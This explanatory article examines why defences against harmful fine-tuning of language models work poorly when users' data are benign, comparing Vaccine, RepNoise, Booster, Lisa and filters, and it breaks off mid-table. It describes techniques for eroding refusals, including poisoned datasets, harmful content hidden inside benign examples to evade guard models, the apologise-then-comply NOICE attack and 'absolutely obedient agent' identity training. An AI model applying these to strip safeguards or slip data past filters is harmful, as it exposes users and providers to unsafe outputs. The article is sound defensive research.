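# Why defences against harmful fine-tuning lose their signal on benign data

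## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and where defences use harmful examples

Large language models learn from text that includes instructions for crime, abuse and self-harm, so before release developers give them safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adapts a model to one job, such as answering a bank's customers or solving school maths problems. It can undo part of the safety training. This happens readily when the fine-tuning data pair harmful requests with helpful answers, but it can also happen when the data contain no such examples.

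Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, many of which use harmful examples. Some researchers think these defences get little signal when a user's data are benign. Whether that is true depends largely on where the defence gets its harmful examples.

### What training changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the training data. For fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), use a loss of this form:

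L(w) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; w)

Here w stands for the model's weights. Each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ, and p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. An answer adds less to the loss as its probability rises, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), measures how fast the loss rises as each weight grows. For each batch of examples, training computes the gradient and takes a small step against it, w ← w − η∇L(w), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. One pass through the data is an epoch. When the examples are harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the same calculation gives the harmful gradient, and a step against it makes the model more likely to comply with such requests.

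The sum in L(w) includes only the user's examples. If none of them are refusals and a change in the weights improves the maths answers but weakens refusals, the loss reflects only the improvement, and nothing in the update corrects the weakened refusals.

Many fine-tuning services leave most of the model's weights unchanged. Microsoft's Foundry service uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to make training cheaper. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product BA to W, where B is a 4,096 × 8 matrix and A is an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, one for every 256 in W. Everything the model learns from the user's data is therefore stored in BA, separate from the safety-trained weights, and some defences work by restricting or editing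 BA.

### The two stages of a fine-tuning service

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning services as having two stages. In the first, the alignment stage, the provider trains a model to refuse harmful requests. It may use refusal examples, each pairing a harmful request with a safe answer. It may also use human preferences, either by rewarding the kinds of answer that people rated higher (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or by training directly on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). In the second stage, a user uploads a dataset, and the provider fine-tunes the aligned model on it and serves the result. The user controls only the data, while the provider controls the algorithm and its settings.

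Providers do not usually repeat the alignment stage after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues explain that alignment sets are large, so repeating the training for every user would cost too much, and that more safety training could damage the skill the user wanted. They write p for the share of harmful examples in the user's set. A set is benign if p = 0 and poisoned if p is above zero, whether the user added the harmful examples deliberately or failed to notice them.

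Working fine-tuning services add checks before and after the second stage. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page from the GPT-4 period, describes a filter that screens the uploaded data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training. Simulated conversations then test the fine-tuned model before the user may deploy it. A benign dataset contains nothing for the filter to detect, so only the later test could catch a loss of refusals. OpenAI, whose service supplied some of the early evidence, is closing its self-serve version. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will take no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can still fine-tune it without going through a provider.

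### The 2023 finding on ordinary data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, adjusting all of Llama's weights. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

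Two of the training sets, Alpaca and Dolly, were public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. One epoch on Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, to 23.9% and 12.1%. Harmful data raised them far more. Five epochs on just ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred examples raised Llama's to 80.0%.

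One of the researchers' datasets is only arguably benign. It consists of ten conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out harmless requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten, and no conversation contains a harmful request with a compliant answer. Fine-tuning on them still raised the harmfulness rate from zero to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama. Microsoft requires at least ten examples for a fine-tuning job and tells users that so few will not noticeably influence the model's responses, but these ten were enough to weaken refusals.

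Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the damage from ordinary data. New training may overwrite old training, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one reduces the other. Fine-tuning on Alpaca generally did more damage with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta's guidelines recommend.

Later work confirms that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, for example, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse in refusals to changes inside the model after 100 benign examples. This does not happen every time. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the choice of benign examples matters. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples.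 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% of harmful requests before training and 95% after, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 100% to 99%. Huang and colleagues likewise report that training on SST-2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative, hardly changed their measure of harm. They had chosen a low learning rate for their fine-tuning experiments partly because it did not raise that measure much. If plain fine-tuning does no damage in an experiment, the experiment cannot show whether a defence works on benign data, because there is no damage to prevent.

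### Measuring the loss of refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate, as Li and colleagues define it for this setting, is one minus the refusal rate. They compute both by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This takes little computation but misclassifies some answers. Gibberish counts as a successful attack, and an answer that opens with an apology and then complies counts as a refusal. The NOICE attack trains models to apologise and then comply in this way. The harmful score, which depends less on stock phrases, is the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better.

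Metric names such as "harmfulness score" and "attack success rate" don't reliably indicate what a paper measured. Huang and colleagues found that, under such names, some papers used GPT-4 as the judge, some used a moderation model and one matched strings. Li and colleagues define their harmful score as an average of continuous ratings, but later in the same survey they report it as a proportion of harmful outputs.

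The choice of prompts can change the result even more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before fine-tuning refused 82% of one set of 100 harmful requests, 74% of 50 requests from the standard AdvBench collection, and at most about 2% of 99 prompts from a jailbreak experiment. System prompts also have an effect. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's initial harmfulness rate was 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%, and they attribute the differences to the system prompt used with each training set.

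Papers also differ in their starting models. Most begin with a chat model that its developer has already aligned, such as Llama-2-7b-Chat. Huang and colleagues begin with the unaligned Llama-2-7B and align it themselves, training on 1,000 examples for 50 epochs. Refusals trained this way may not weaken at the same rate as those Meta trained.

A harmful score of 20% in one paper and 30% in another doesn't show which defence is better. A useful comparison is between a defended model and a plainly fine-tuned one in the same experiment, with the same data, judge, prompts and starting model. It also needs to include accuracy on the user's task, because a defence could preserve refusals by stopping the model from learning anything.

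### Three places where harmful data can sit

A defence has to distinguish changes that endanger refusals from changes that do not, and most defences use data to do this. The data may be the defender's reference data, used either at the alignment stage or during fine-tuning, or the user's own dataset.

At the alignment stage, ordinary safety training lowers f(w), the loss on refusal examples. Defences such as RepNoise and Booster add terms that depend on h(w), the loss on harmful examples, aiming to produce a model that later training cannot easily push towards compliance. The provider does all of this before any user supplies data, so the resulting model is the same whether the user's dataset is poisoned or benign.

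Defences can also use reference data during the user's fine-tuning job. SafeInstr mixes refusal examples into the user's data, and Lisa alternates between training on refusal examples and on the user's data. In the simplest mixture, each step moves the weights w against ∇L(w) + λ∇f(w), where L is the loss on the user's data and λ sets the weight of the refusal loss f. A benign user set changes L but leaves the refusal term λ∇f(w) in the update.

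Other defences look for harmful examples in the user's own dataset. Filters remove them, while SEAL, a method that ranks the user's examples by safety, gives the unsafe ones less weight. If the dataset has no harmful examples, a perfect filter removes nothing, and fine-tuning proceeds as it would without the filter. Real filters also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless examples and missed 7.71% of harmful ones.

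When a user fine-tunes on benign data, a filter that searches that data for harmful content has nothing to detect. A defence that relies on separate harmful reference data still has a signal during its own training, but it is unclear whether the protection carries over to the user's fine-tuning. RepNoise, for example, makes harmful answers hard to learn, but fine-tuning on maths problems doesn't involve learning harmful answers and may weaken refusals in some other way.

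Reference data come in two kinds that papers often merge: harmful examples, which show compliance and help a defence work out what to block or erase, and refusal examples, which show the behaviour to keep. In the table where Huang and colleagues summarise defences, a single column headed "Harmful Dataset" lists BeaverTails, a collection of safe and harmful answers to harmful prompts, for both Vaccine, which trains only on the safe answers, and RepNoise, which needs the harmful ones too. The same column lists Alpaca and a set of maths problems for other defences. Antidote, which deletes weights after fine-tuning, relies on a "re-alignment dataset". The name suggests refusals, but Li and colleagues say the dataset is used to find the weights that matter most for producing harmful content. The two surveys also give different accounts of T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine. Huang and colleagues say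 it uses only refusal examples, while Li and colleagues say it chooses layers by the size of the harmful gradient.

Adding refusal examples to a benign fine-tuning set can reduce the harm done to a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to Alpaca, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo after training fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 was no better, with a rate of 22.1%. When they added 100 refusal examples to 100 harmful ones, the rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. The refusal examples removed about three quarters of the rise on the harmful set and less than half of it on Alpaca. The proportion of refusal examples differed between the two experiments, so this is only weak evidence that damage from benign data is harder to repair.

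Surveys and toolkits usually sort defences by when they act. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a benchmarking toolkit, and *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a new defence, both do this. Timing affects how much computation the provider has to do. The provider runs an alignment-stage defence once, as *Antibody* points out, but has to run Lisa's extra steps for every user. However, sorting by timing alone puts Vaccine and RepNoise in the same class, although only RepNoise needs harmful examples. The table below lists both when each defence acts and what data it uses.

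| Family of defence | Data it needs | When it needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation (Vaccine) | Refusal examples | Alignment stage |
| Representation noising and simulated harmful training (RepNoise, Booster) | Harmful and refusal examples | Alignment stage |
| Mixing in refusals (SafeInstr, Lisa) | Refusal examples | During fine-tuning |
| Safety probes | Reference answers to harmful requests | During fine-tuning |
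| Parameter protection (SaLoRA) | A few refusal examples | Before fine-tuning, to set limits on the update |
| Parameter protection (Safe LoRA) | No examples; aligned and unaligned weights of one model | After fine-tuning |
| Scoring the user's examples (SEAL) | The user's own set and a safety reference set | Before or during fine-tuning |
| Pruning harmful weights (Antidote) | Harmful examples | After fine-tuning |

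Unlike the other defences, Safe LoRA needs no examples, harmful or benign. It treats the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment as the safety direction, and corrects the layers of the user's LoRA update that differ too much from that direction.

Huang and colleagues infer from how the defences work that those built on a simulated harmful set, such as RepNoise and Booster, are probably more effective against harmful data. They expect defences that limit how far the model can drift to help with both harmful and benign sets. They decline to rank the defences on published results because the papers tested such different things. They list the RepNoise paper as using harmful training sets, the SaLoRA paper as using a benign one, and the Vaccine, Booster and Lisa papers as varying p and allowing it to be zero.

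## Three explanations for weaker protection on benign data

Researchers disagree about why benign data weaken refusals, and their explanations have different consequences for defences built around harmful examples. A benign dataset may contain nothing for such a defence to act on (a missing signal). Benign training may push the weights in partly the same direction as harmful training, in which case harmful reference data should still help (a shared direction). Or benign training may weaken refusals through a mechanism that harmful reference data don't capture (a different route). Some researchers hold more than one view.

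### A missing signal

One possible explanation is that researchers designed the defences for datasets that contain harmful examples. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which proposes a defence called VaccineBooster, assumes an attacker who mixes harmful examples into an ordinary dataset. The provider does not know the harmful share p, so it cannot fit the defence to a particular attack. *Antibody* also assumes a mixture of benign and harmful examples.

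If b is the loss on the benign examples and h the loss on the harmful ones, the gradient of the user's whole dataset is

∇L(w) = (1 − p)∇b(w) + p∇h(w)

A defence that makes ∇h small, so that the model learns little from harmful examples, shrinks only the second term. At p = 0 that term is already zero, so fine-tuning follows ∇b as it would without a defence. Booster is close to this kind of defence. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing whether safety training survives tampering, describes it as limiting how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would lower the harmful loss.

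The argument has a gap, because an alignment-stage defence also changes the weights that fine-tuning starts from, and this changes ∇b. That might protect refusals on benign data, but only as a side effect.

*TamperBench* describes Booster, T-Vaccine and TAR as defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates an attacker training the model on harmful data for several steps, and then adjusts the original weights so that the model still refuses after such an attack. *TamperBench* lists RSN-Tune as a defence against damage from benign data. RSN-Tune finds the neurons that consistently respond to harmful requests, leaves out those also needed for general tasks, and trains the remaining ones on refusals.

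Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*. They propose SAP, a defence for ordinary task training, and say that Vaccine and Booster were meant for the alignment stage and for adversarial attacks. This describes the purpose of the two defences. They do not say that either has no signal on benign data, and they include both in their benign tests.

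Filters are the clearest case. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *DataShield* that moderation tools such as Llama Guard miss the benign examples that weaken refusals. They blame the tools' training data, which do not cover benign examples well enough. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about toxicity detectors in general.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, studied a case between openly harmful and fully benign data. They placed harmful questions and answers inside otherwise benign examples, which made the examples much harder for guard models to detect. They say existing defences work well when an attacker mixes in harmful content openly. Because their dataset still contains a harmful signal, their result supports the narrower claim that a filter that judges whole examples needs the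 harmful content to be conspicuous.

For alignment-stage defences, the missing-signal explanation is mostly inferred from their stated purpose, which sources describe differently. Li and colleagues write of immunity to malicious fine-tuning, whereas *SafeTuneBed* says these defences harden a model against later fine-tuning, whether "benign or malicious".

### A shared direction

Wu and colleagues argue that training on a useful task also moves a model towards harmful behaviour. They measure safety with a loss that compares two answers to the same harmful request. In the notation used here, with f for the loss on refusal examples, it is

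s(w) = f(w) − h(w)

A low value of s means that the model assigns high probability to refusals and low probability to compliant answers, so the gradient ∇s points towards less safe weights. A small step on benign data, −η∇b, changes s by about −η∇b·∇s. If −∇b and ∇s point partly the same way, this change is positive and the model becomes less safe, even though no training example is harmful. Wu and colleagues report such an overlap in Llama-2 trained on Alpaca.

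If they are right, a defence does not need harmful examples in the user's data, because the defender can compute ∇s from its own pairs of safe and harmful answers without using p. SAP computes ∇s at every training step, then temporarily alters the model's internal activations so that a move in the harmful direction would raise the user's loss instead of lowering it.

Research on data selection gives some support to this view. He, Xia and Henderson looked for the benign examples that do the most damage. According to *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), those examples lie close to harmful ones in the model's internal representations and in their gradients. *GradShield* (2026) cites a later study in which a small number of outliers from benign datasets moved a model's weights into a harmful region. A defender with harmful reference data could look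 for such examples even in a dataset with no harmful content.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, also expect harmful reference data to help on benign sets, but for a different reason. They argue that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and that harmful fine-tuning merely brings it back into use. Their defence, RepNoise, is meant to remove this knowledge by pushing the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. If it succeeds, it should matter less why the model stopped refusing, because the model has less harmful knowledge to draw on. Their stated aim is to limit the loss of safety whether the fine-tuning data are benign or harmful.

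This version of the argument requires only that harmful answers depend on the same internal mechanism, whatever training weakened the refusals. Benign and harmful gradients need not point the same way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some evidence for this shared mechanism. After benign fine-tuning, its pruned models, which had some weights removed, were less harmful than the unpruned ones.

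RepNoise reduced the damage from fine-tuning on the "absolutely obedient agent" conversations of Qi and colleagues, but on Alpaca the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one. The Alpaca result contradicts Rosati and colleagues' claim that RepNoise defends against both datasets. RepNoise also depends heavily on its reference data. It resisted kinds of harm held out from the same collection, but failed against harmful examples from other collections. Benign data differ from the reference set even more, although a defence that had removed the harmful knowledge would not need the two to match.

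### A different route

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, accept that some fine-tuning gradients can weaken refusals from the first step, but they focus more on tasks whose gradients look safe at first. In their account, refusals depend strongly on a few directions in weight space. Moving the weights along these directions does a lot of damage, which grows with the square of the distance, while moving them in other directions does little.

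Suppose the benign gradient g starts at right angles to all the sensitive directions. If it never changed, the weights would never move along them. But the gradient turns as the weights move. After a short training time t, the total movement is approximately

w(t) − w(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

where H, the matrix of second derivatives of the benign loss, describes how the gradient turns. The first term has no component along the sensitive directions, but the second may have one. The movement along them then grows as t², and the damage, which depends on its square, grows as t⁴. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by sixteen, so refusals could seem stable and then fail quickly.

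Springer and colleagues prove a version of this result under three conditions: a few directions hold nearly all the sensitivity, the gradient starts almost at right angles to them, and the curvature bends training towards them. They call the damage inevitable when these conditions hold. The proof does not establish that any particular model and dataset meet the conditions, and the third is the hardest to check. They also conclude that defences which constrain only the gradient's direction, for example by projecting updates away from sensitive directions, address only the start of the problem. They call the curvature effect "invisible to all existing defenses".

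Guo and colleagues place the damage in the model's last layers. They think safety training mainly teaches a model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disturbs this routing while the model still recognises the requests as harmful. They also consider gradient conflict, the idea that some benign examples push directly against safety. In their tests, avoiding those examples generally reduced the damage, but fine-tuning on the remaining examples still broke refusals. They conclude that conflict is sufficient to cause the collapse but not necessary.

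Zhang and colleagues, who also make the missing-signal argument about filters, explain the damage similarly. They say that after benign fine-tuning, a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but becomes more compliant in general.

If these accounts are right, a harmful gradient may be a poor guide to the damage done by benign data. It reflects how a model learns to give harmful answers, but the danger here is that the model still recognises harmful requests and stops refusing them. Refusal examples would be a better reference. Springer and colleagues estimated the sensitive directions from safe answers alone, and Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples.

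Harmful examples can still be useful even if benign data weaken safety by a different route. *DataShield* scores each benign example by how far it would shift the model towards compliance. It finds the direction for compliance inside the model by comparing compliant and refusing answers to the same harmful requests, so harmful answers help even though the user's data contain none.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists work that suggests two further explanations. Alignment may affect little beyond the first words of an answer, and fine-tuned models may drift back towards their behaviour before alignment. Neither requires a push along the harmful gradient, so both count as the different route in the tests below.

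### What each explanation predicts

One way to test these explanations is to delete the harmful examples from a defence's reference data, keep its refusal examples and all other settings, and fine-tune the model on a benign set. If benign and harmful training share a direction, the defence should now protect refusals less well. If the signal was already missing, the deletion should make no difference. If benign training weakens refusals by a different route, the deletion should make little difference and might help, while deleting the refusal examples should weaken protection more.

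Another test is to measure the angle between benign and harmful gradients. Researchers usually report its cosine, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. In a model with 7 billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so even a small positive cosine can be far above chance. It may still reflect something that all question-and-answer data have in common, so researchers need a second benign dataset for comparison.

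It also matters which gradient represents harm. Because Wu and colleagues subtract one loss from another, their overlap has two parts:

−∇b·∇s = −∇b·∇f + ∇b·∇h

The first part is positive when benign training raises the loss on refusals, and the second when it lowers the loss on harmful answers. Only the second is an overlap with the harmful gradient. The sum could be positive because the model is forgetting its refusals, which would fit the different-route explanation equally well. However, Wu and colleagues separately report that the loss on harmful answers falls. Springer and colleagues expect little overlap with the sensitive directions at the start of training and more later, so a single early measurement cannot rule out their account.

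The remaining test compares how much a defence helps on benign and poisoned sets. The raw difference in harmful scores can mislead, because harmful data usually do more damage and so leave more for a defence to prevent. A fairer measure is the share of the damage prevented:

R = 1 − (rise in harmful score with the defence) / (rise with plain fine-tuning)

Suppose plain fine-tuning raises the harmful score by 10 points on a benign set and 50 on a poisoned one, and a defence cuts those increases to 5 and 25. The defence prevents a five times larger increase on the poisoned set, yet R is 0.5 on both. If the signal were missing on benign data, R would be close to zero on the benign set and positive on the poisoned one. If benign and harmful updates share a direction, R should be positive on both, though perhaps lower on the benign set if benign updates only partly follow the harmful gradient.

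| Test | Missing signal | Shared direction | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete harmful reference data, then train on a benign set | No change in protection | Less protection | Little change, or more protection |
| Measure the angle between benign and harmful gradients | No firm prediction | Clearly below 90° | May stay near 90° while refusals weaken |
| Compare R for a defence built on harmful examples | Positive on poisoned data, near zero on benign data | Positive on both | Positive on poisoned data, zero or negative on benign data |

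The missing-signal and different-route explanations lead to similar predictions for defences built on harmful examples, and both could be true. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to test defences that protect refusals directly, by limiting changes to the last layers or tracking the sensitive directions during training. These defences should work on benign data if the different-route explanation is right.

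The explanations part on three questions:

- When the user's data are benign, does anything in the defence still change how the model trains?
- Does benign training move the weights along the harmful gradient far enough to account for the lost refusals?
- On a benign set, do harmful reference examples add any protection that refusal examples alone do not give?

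## Embedding perturbation: Vaccine and T-Vaccine

Vaccine is an alignment-stage defence that trains a model to keep refusing even when its internal activations shift. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) designed it for poisoned datasets, but it learns only from refusal examples, so a lack of harmful examples does not change its training. T-Vaccine, a later variant, needs harmful examples, but only to choose which layers to train.

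### Harmful embedding drift

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama2-7B. For each word or piece of a word, every layer outputs a list of numbers called a hidden embedding and passes it to the next layer. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from W to W + W′, its output for an input x becomes

(W + W′)x = Wx + W′x

The extra term W′x is the drift. Huang and colleagues measured it by running the same refusal examples through a model before and after fine-tuning and taking the length of the difference between the embeddings.

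Vaccine describes fine-tuning Llama2-7B on SST2, a sentiment-labelling task, mixed with different shares of harmful examples. As the harmful share rose, the model's embeddings drifted further, and the loss on refusal examples and the harmful score increased. The paper names this effect harmful embedding drift and conjectures that it causes the loss of refusals, because the shifted embeddings may no longer carry the right information about the request. In one run, the drift began to climb at about step 1,000 and the refusal loss at about step 1,500. This order fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, since both increases could result from the same changes in the weights.

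Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so even benign data shift the embeddings of harmful requests. Whether preparing a model for this drift helps depends on how far benign data move the embeddings, and in which directions.

### Vaccine's objective

Where ordinary safety training lowers the refusal loss f(w), Vaccine lowers the highest value that this loss could reach if something disturbed the embeddings slightly:

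min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(w, ε) ]

Here ε = (ε₁, …, ε_L) contains one perturbation for each of the L layers, added to that layer's output. Their combined length ‖ε‖ may not exceed ρ, which the provider chooses. When ρ = 0, the objective is the same as in ordinary safety training.

Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take too much computation, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight line near the current embeddings:

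f(w, ε) ≈ f(w, 0) + ε₁·g₁ + … + ε_L·g_L

where g_l is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to layer l's embedding. For a given length, ε raises this sum most when it points the same way as the gradients, which gives

ε_l = ρ g_l / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_L‖²)

The denominator is the same for every layer, so the layers to which the refusal loss is most sensitive receive the largest disturbances.

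Each training step runs the model forward and backward twice on the same batch of refusal examples:

1. The first pass computes the gradients g_l and, from them, the disturbances ε_l. It does not change the weights.
2. The second pass adds ε_l to each layer's output, computes the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the weights, and updates them.

The perturbations occur only during alignment training. The finished model runs normally, and later fine-tuning on the user's data is standard. The second pass roughly doubles the time per alignment step for Llama2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on an A100, and adds about 0.1 GB of memory.

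In principle, the protection works whatever causes the drift. A model that still refuses under the worst disturbance of length ρ would also refuse under any other disturbance of that length, including one caused by training on maths problems. The protection may fail in practice because the straight-line formula only approximates the worst case, the training covers only the provider's own refusal examples, and fine-tuning may move the embeddings further than ρ.

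### One step with a two-number embedding

Suppose a model has a single embedding of two numbers, e = (0.2, 0.1), and refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s = 3e₁ + 4e₂. Training adjusts e directly, which keeps the arithmetic short. At the start s = 1, so the model refuses with probability 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

The first pass finds the gradient of the loss, (−0.81, −1.08). Dividing it by its length gives (−0.6, −0.8), and with ρ = 0.5 the disturbance is ε = (−0.3, −0.4). In the second pass, the disturbed embedding is (−0.1, −0.3), which gives s = −1.5, a refusal probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70. The gradient is now (−2.45, −3.27), about three times as long as the first. Vaccine applies this second gradient to the original embedding. The table compares the result with an ordinary training step, using a learning rate of 0.1 for both.

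| | Ordinary step | Vaccine step |
|---|---|---|
| New embedding | (0.28, 0.21) | (0.45, 0.43) |
| Probability of refusal | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Probability of refusal if fine-tuning later shifts the embedding by (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.30 | 0.63 |

Ordinary training would also reach 0.95, but it would take more steps because its gradient shrinks as refusal becomes likely. Vaccine's gradient stays large until the model would refuse even with the disturbance added. The calculation uses the model's probability of refusing, not its probability of giving a harmful answer.

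### Which examples Vaccine needs

Huang and colleagues trained Vaccine on 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, taken from BeaverTails. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, which proposes the Bayesian Data Scheduler, wrongly states that Vaccine perturbs embeddings "using a harmful dataset", and its comparison table lists harmful data as a requirement of Vaccine. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, confirm that Vaccine trains only on the alignment data, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* also computes the perturbation from refusal examples when it combines Vaccine with Booster. The error is understandable, because the requests are harmful even though the answers are safe, and the perturbation imitates the effect of harmful fine-tuning.

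The error matters for the test of deleting a defence's harmful reference data, because Vaccine has none to delete.

Vaccine would lose its signal if the refusal examples were missing. Suppose a provider replaced them with benign examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. With b for the loss on benign examples, the objective becomes

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of b(w, ε) ]

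The gradients g_l now point towards the perturbation that would most disrupt the model's predictions of the labels, and training makes those predictions robust to it. The objective no longer includes the refusal loss f, so this is generic robustness training. A model that had already learned to refuse might gain some protection by accident, since the same layers process harmful and benign requests. It might also lose some of its refusals, as it can in other benign training. This training would not teach refusal to a model that had not already learned it.

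### Vaccine's results on clean and poisoned data

Huang and colleagues aligned two copies of Llama2-7B on the refusal examples, one with Vaccine and one with ordinary safety training. They then gave both the same plain fine-tuning on 1,000 SST2 examples, of which up to 20% were harmful. A moderation model judged both models' answers to 500 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table gives the harmful scores in per cent.

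| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 48.6 | 42.4 | 6.2 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 3.4 |

Vaccine cost little accuracy on the task. It scored between 92.6% and 95.0%, against 94.2% to 94.8% for ordinary alignment.

The 6.2-point gap on clean data may mean only that Vaccine produced a safer model to begin with, not that it protects against benign fine-tuning. The Vaccine model's harmful score was already 43.8% before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on clean data slightly lowered it.

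Huang and colleagues give no matching starting score for the ordinarily aligned model, but another of their baselines, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), suggests what it might be. EWC also starts from ordinary alignment, then penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for that alignment. Its harmful score was 50.6% at every share of harmful data from 0% to 20%, so it probably stayed close to its starting value. If so, ordinary alignment began about 7 points above Vaccine, which is enough to explain the whole gap on clean data.

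The same estimate makes the results on poisoned data less impressive. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score would have risen by 4.6 points after ordinary alignment and by 4.4 after Vaccine, so Vaccine would have prevented almost none of the increase. With 20%, the score would have risen more after Vaccine (12.8 points) than after ordinary alignment (9.4 points). Vaccine would have held the score steady only at the lower shares of harmful data, where it would still have risen after ordinary alignment. These figures are rough because they depend on a starting score inferred from EWC, which also used a different arrangement of LoRA matrices.

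Later experiments began with much safer models. On clean data, Liu and colleagues found harmful scores of 1.0% after ordinary alignment and 1.2% after Vaccine, although Vaccine reduced the damage from poisoned data in the same comparison. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* reports clean-data scores of 1.3% for both methods. In both experiments, Vaccine had little damage to prevent on clean data.

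Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning without harmful examples did not effectively break alignment on any of the three datasets they simulated, whatever the number of examples. In an appendix, they dispute Qi and colleagues' finding that benign fine-tuning consistently degrades safety, and conclude that the effect depends on the model and the dataset. Their runs without harmful examples therefore can't show whether Vaccine would preserve refusals when benign data does weaken them.

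SST2 also makes harm hard to measure because its answers are single words. The harmful score of an unaligned Llama2-7B fell from 72.6% to about 34% after fine-tuning on clean SST2, but the model had not learned to refuse. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it answered "counterfeit", which the moderation model classed as harmless. Short answers could hide a loss of refusals in the aligned models too.

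The Vaccine model did much worse on maths problems, which call for longer answers, than on SST2. With 5% harmful data mixed in, its harmful score was 65.0%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary alignment. This result can't be attributed to the maths problems alone, because the maths dataset was at least four times as large as the SST2 one, so it contained at least four times as many harmful examples, and training ran for 50 epochs instead of 20. Fine-tuning on the same maths problems without harmful data would separate the effect of the problems from that of the harmful examples.

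Longer fine-tuning weakens Vaccine's protection. On SST2 with 5% harmful data, increasing the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples raised the harmful score from 41.4% to 55.4% with Vaccine and from 49.6% to 61.4% with ordinary alignment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later concluded in *Panacea* that a model "vaccinated" in advance needs only a few fine-tuning steps to learn harmful knowledge.

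### Does the direction of the perturbation matter?

Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the computed perturbation with random noise, while still training on refusal examples. The noise still perturbs the embeddings, but it doesn't depend on the refusal loss.

| Perturbation during alignment | Harmful score (%) | Accuracy on SST2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the refusal gradient, ρ = 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
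| Random noise, variance 0.001 | 56.4 | 93.8 |
| Random noise, variance 0.005 | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| Random noise, variance 1 | 16.6 | 46.6 |

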